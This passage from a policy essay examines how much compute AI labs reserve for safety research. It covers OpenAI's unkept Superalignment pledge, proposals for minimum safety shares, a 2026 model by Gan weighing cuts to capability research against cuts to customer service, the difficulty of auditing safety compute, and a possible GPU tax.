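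These accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute them. They also cover only one team, and other OpenAI staff may have done safety research with other compute. But the accounts agree that the team got far less than the pledge suggested.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the wording would have weakened it, because one-fifth of the compute secured to date is a fixed amount. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity when it makes such a promise, and its capacity doubles every year. The promised compute would stay at 20 units, which is 20 per cent of capacity in the first year, 10 per cent in the second, 5 per cent in the third and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. A promise of one-fifth of all compute would have come to 160 units in the fourth year.

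As the report about old hardware suggests, a safety team's share of GPU-hours can also overstate its share of computing power. Suppose a firm has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and a new chip does five times as much work per hour. If the safety team gets all the old chips, it has 20 per cent of the GPU-hours but less than 5 per cent of the computing power. A rule that reserves a share of compute for safety research therefore has to weight hours by chip performance, as Canada's Reference GPU Unit does.

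The refusals need not have been in bad faith. When chips are short, a safety team that has to ask for GPUs keeps losing them to uses that earn the company more. A pledge is supposed to prevent this, but this one left the decision with the same managers and gave outsiders no way to check whether it was kept.

### Other proposals for a minimum share

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposed that the leading labs agree to commit a percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. Under such an agreement, unlike a pledge by a single lab, no lab would fall behind the others by keeping its commitment. The choice between profits and hours matters because a commitment based on profits would have required nothing from OpenAI in 2025, when its costs were well over twice its revenue.

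In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. For a developer that uses 6 per cent of its research compute for safety, as Anthropic did in the week it measured, a third would be more than a fivefold increase. Budgets also cover salaries, so a firm could meet part of the requirement by hiring. That makes sense for research that needs more thought than compute, but a large staff without enough GPUs could struggle to do its research, as the Superalignment team did.

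The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Gan, the 2026 proposal would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit the model a lab may use for research, and cap monthly risk. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* argues for a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and spread its benefits widely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Semafor reports that critics who favour faster AI development have dismissed its premise that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity.

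Kokotajlo also supports smaller steps that a government could take sooner. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, one example is a rule that 80 per cent of compute must serve customers and 20 per cent may go to research and development. Anthropic used about 66 per cent of its compute for research, training and internal work in the first half of 2026, so it would have to cut that share by more than two-thirds. If safety counted as research and stayed at 6 per cent of research compute, its share of all compute would fall from about 4 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Keeping safety compute at its old level would take about a fifth of the remaining research compute. This is a good reason to pair a minimum for customers with a separate minimum for safety, as the AI Futures Project does.

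*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that a slowdown should aim more to increase safety effort and the safety tax developers can bear than to gain time. A lab two weeks ahead of its rivals can't accept a safety measure that delays it by two months, however much compute its safety team has.

IFP, a think tank, proposes shifting resources only if a lab's automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. A regulator would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set the thresholds. A lab that crossed one would get incentives to move compute and staff either to serving customers and building applications, or to making automated research safer. This would not divert resources while the danger was low, but someone would have to notice in time that a lab had crossed a threshold.

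### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety leaves less for other uses. In a working paper from November 2026, Gan asks which use should be cut. His imaginary lab starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent in serving customers. The paper covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of a programmer and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. In the paper's scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent probability that people permanently lose control of AI along the way.

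Only a cut to capability research makes the takeoff period longer. With Gan's square-root rule for research speed, and total compute that doubles every six months, the length of the period in months, T, is given by

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/m

where m is research speed relative to the original plan. At full speed m is 1 and T is 18. If the lab halves the share of compute for capability research, m falls to 0.71 and T rises to 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

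The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to each dangerous system for longer. In the baseline the extra time matters more, so a unit of safety compute reduces risk by 25 per cent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

But the delay also hurts customers, who wait for better models and for the compute freed when research finishes. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute can be used to serve them. Gan compares two extreme cases.

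| | Freed compute can serve customers at once | Freed compute can't serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share of compute after takeoff | 95% | 45% |
| Jump in services when takeoff ends | 64% | 13% |
| Risk reduction per unit of lost services, compute from customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Risk reduction per unit of lost services, compute from capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Cheaper source | Customers | Capability research |

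Taking compute for safety research from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers would get 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff period. If their share would be higher, finishing is so valuable to customers that they should give up compute now to avoid a delay. If it would be lower, capability research should contribute compute.

In this baseline, the timing of safety work matters more than whether its compute comes from customer services or capability research. The model's regulator allows the lab to cut customer services by an amount worth about 2.1 months of average service during the takeoff period. If the lab uses that allowance to hold safety at a constant 14.8 per cent of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If it concentrates safety work at the start, the probability falls to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained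 early provides protection for the rest of the period. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

Several assumptions can change whether the compute should come from capability research or from customers, and Gan recalculated the threshold for each one. In both cases in the previous table, capability research is the cheaper source when the threshold is above 95 per cent, and customers are the cheaper source when it is below 45 per cent.

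| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers' benefit from extra compute levels off much faster | 240% |
| It levels off more slowly | 42.9% |
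| The regulator accepts three times the loss of services | 106.5% |

The benefit to customers may be the most important of these assumptions, since it moves the threshold furthest. Gan cites estimates that the short-run elasticity of demand for language-model tokens is just above 1 in magnitude. In his model, this would mean that extra compute soon adds little for customers, but losing another unit harms them a lot because they already have too little. Capability research should then be worthwhile in almost any circumstances. He warns that demand may be more elastic in the long run.

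Gan concludes that capability research should pay at Anthropic, although the company's accounts, as shown earlier, can't settle the question.

The risk figures rest on assumptions. The starting probability of 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does a figure of 40 per cent under a safety regime. Gan treats the 40 per cent as the result of a one-year pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The fall from 75 to 51 per cent therefore depends on a judgement about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14 per cent, and the threshold stays at 63.5 per cent.

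Gan, the paper's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. The paper's model has only one lab, which has no aims of its own and obeys a regulator who can see what every unit of compute is used for. Such a lab would not have withdrawn its own compute in the first example, so an earmark would have been unnecessary.

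### Telling safety work from capability work

Regulators can detect some uses of compute much more easily than others. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power in one place. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But a training run looks much the same whether it is meant to make a model more honest or better at mathematics. So an inspector could probably check a rule that 80 per cent of compute must serve customers, but a 20 per cent minimum for safety would be much harder to check.

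A discount on compute for safety research gives firms a reason to label work as safety when it also advances capability. In an earlier example, 14 of a company's 100 units of research compute served safety and capability equally. The company could truthfully label those units as safety and get them at half price. The funder would then pay for 7 units, and no new research would happen.

Even accurate labels don't solve the problem, because real safety research can also advance capability. Gan tested a rule that fixes the shares of compute before the regulator knows how safety research works. In the ten versions of the model where safety work didn't advance capability, the fixed rule was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best rule for that version. When safety work did advance capability, the fixed rule was up to 5.9 points worse under the main service budget, with freed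 compute going straight to customers. The lab lost less time and customers lost fewer services in that case, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety research. In this test, knowing whether safety work advanced capability was more useful than knowing how productive it was.

Current agreements don't require the records that an auditor would need. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which covers internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research. Anthropic says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so even a willing company may have to start keeping these records.

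*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar tools for monitoring workloads, and warn that these could leak sensitive information and threaten privacy. Such hardware could show that a lab had run a particular program for a certain number of hours, but people would still have to decide whether the program was safety research.

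The AI Futures Project's condition that safety research be transparent would help with that decision. If a lab has to publish what it did with the compute, outside researchers can object when the "safety" result is a faster training method. Rivals could also read about the method, which makes labelling capability work as safety less attractive to the lab but may speed up capability research elsewhere. Some safety work, such as finding ways to bypass a model's safeguards, is too dangerous to publish in full, and a lab could use this as an excuse for not publishing other work.

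### A tax on GPUs

A government could tax firms' compute and pay other people to do safety research, which would avoid the problem of getting the firms to do it. Gan reports that the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research, on the last page of a 2025 paper about how much to spend on reducing AI risk. The idea is not yet a worked-out proposal.

Suppose the firm with 100 units of compute pays $1 per unit from a fixed budget of $100. A 10 per cent tax raises the price to $1.10, so the firm buys 90.9 units and the government collects $9.09. If the government spends that money on tax-free compute for outside safety researchers, the researchers get 9.1 units. The firm still uses 6 per cent of its compute for safety, which is now 5.5 units, so total safety compute rises from 6 units to 14.5. Even if the firm stops its own safety research because outsiders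 now do it, 9.1 units remain.

The tax compares well with the earmarked gifts, and the government needs no outside money. It is also easy to enforce, because counting chips is simpler than classifying research. Exempting safety compute inside firms would again require someone to decide what counts as safety, so taxing all chips and spending the proceeds separately is probably better.

Who bears the tax depends partly on how the government spends the revenue. If the government spends it on researchers' salaries, a $10 tax on $100 of chips lowers the seller's price by about $8.30, so buyers pay only $1.70 more, given the earlier elasticities for scarce chips (0.2 for supply and 1 for demand). If the government spends it on chips, those purchases replace the demand that the tax removed, so the seller's price doesn't fall and other buyers bear the whole tax. Those buyers include universities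 and hospitals, which would need a grant or a refund to keep the compute they have.

In the United States, a 10 per cent tax would roughly cancel what a profitable company gains from the write-off and the sales tax exemption. Ending that relief would have a similar effect on the price. It would look odd to subsidise chips and also tax them to pay for the consequences. But a tax in one country gives firms a reason to build data centres in another, as Virginia's experience with its exemption suggests.

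The tax would raise a lot of money by the standards of safety research. One per cent of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026 is about $90 million, more than twice NSF's five-year award for running NAIRR. Spending that much well would be difficult, because a tax doesn't relieve the field's shortage of researchers, grantmakers and access to the best models.

A government can offset an earmark just as a firm can. Suppose it already spends $60 million a year on safety research and introduces a GPU tax that raises $100 million for the same purpose. If the finance ministry then withdraws the original $60 million, safety funding rises by only $40 million, even though all the tax revenue goes to safety.
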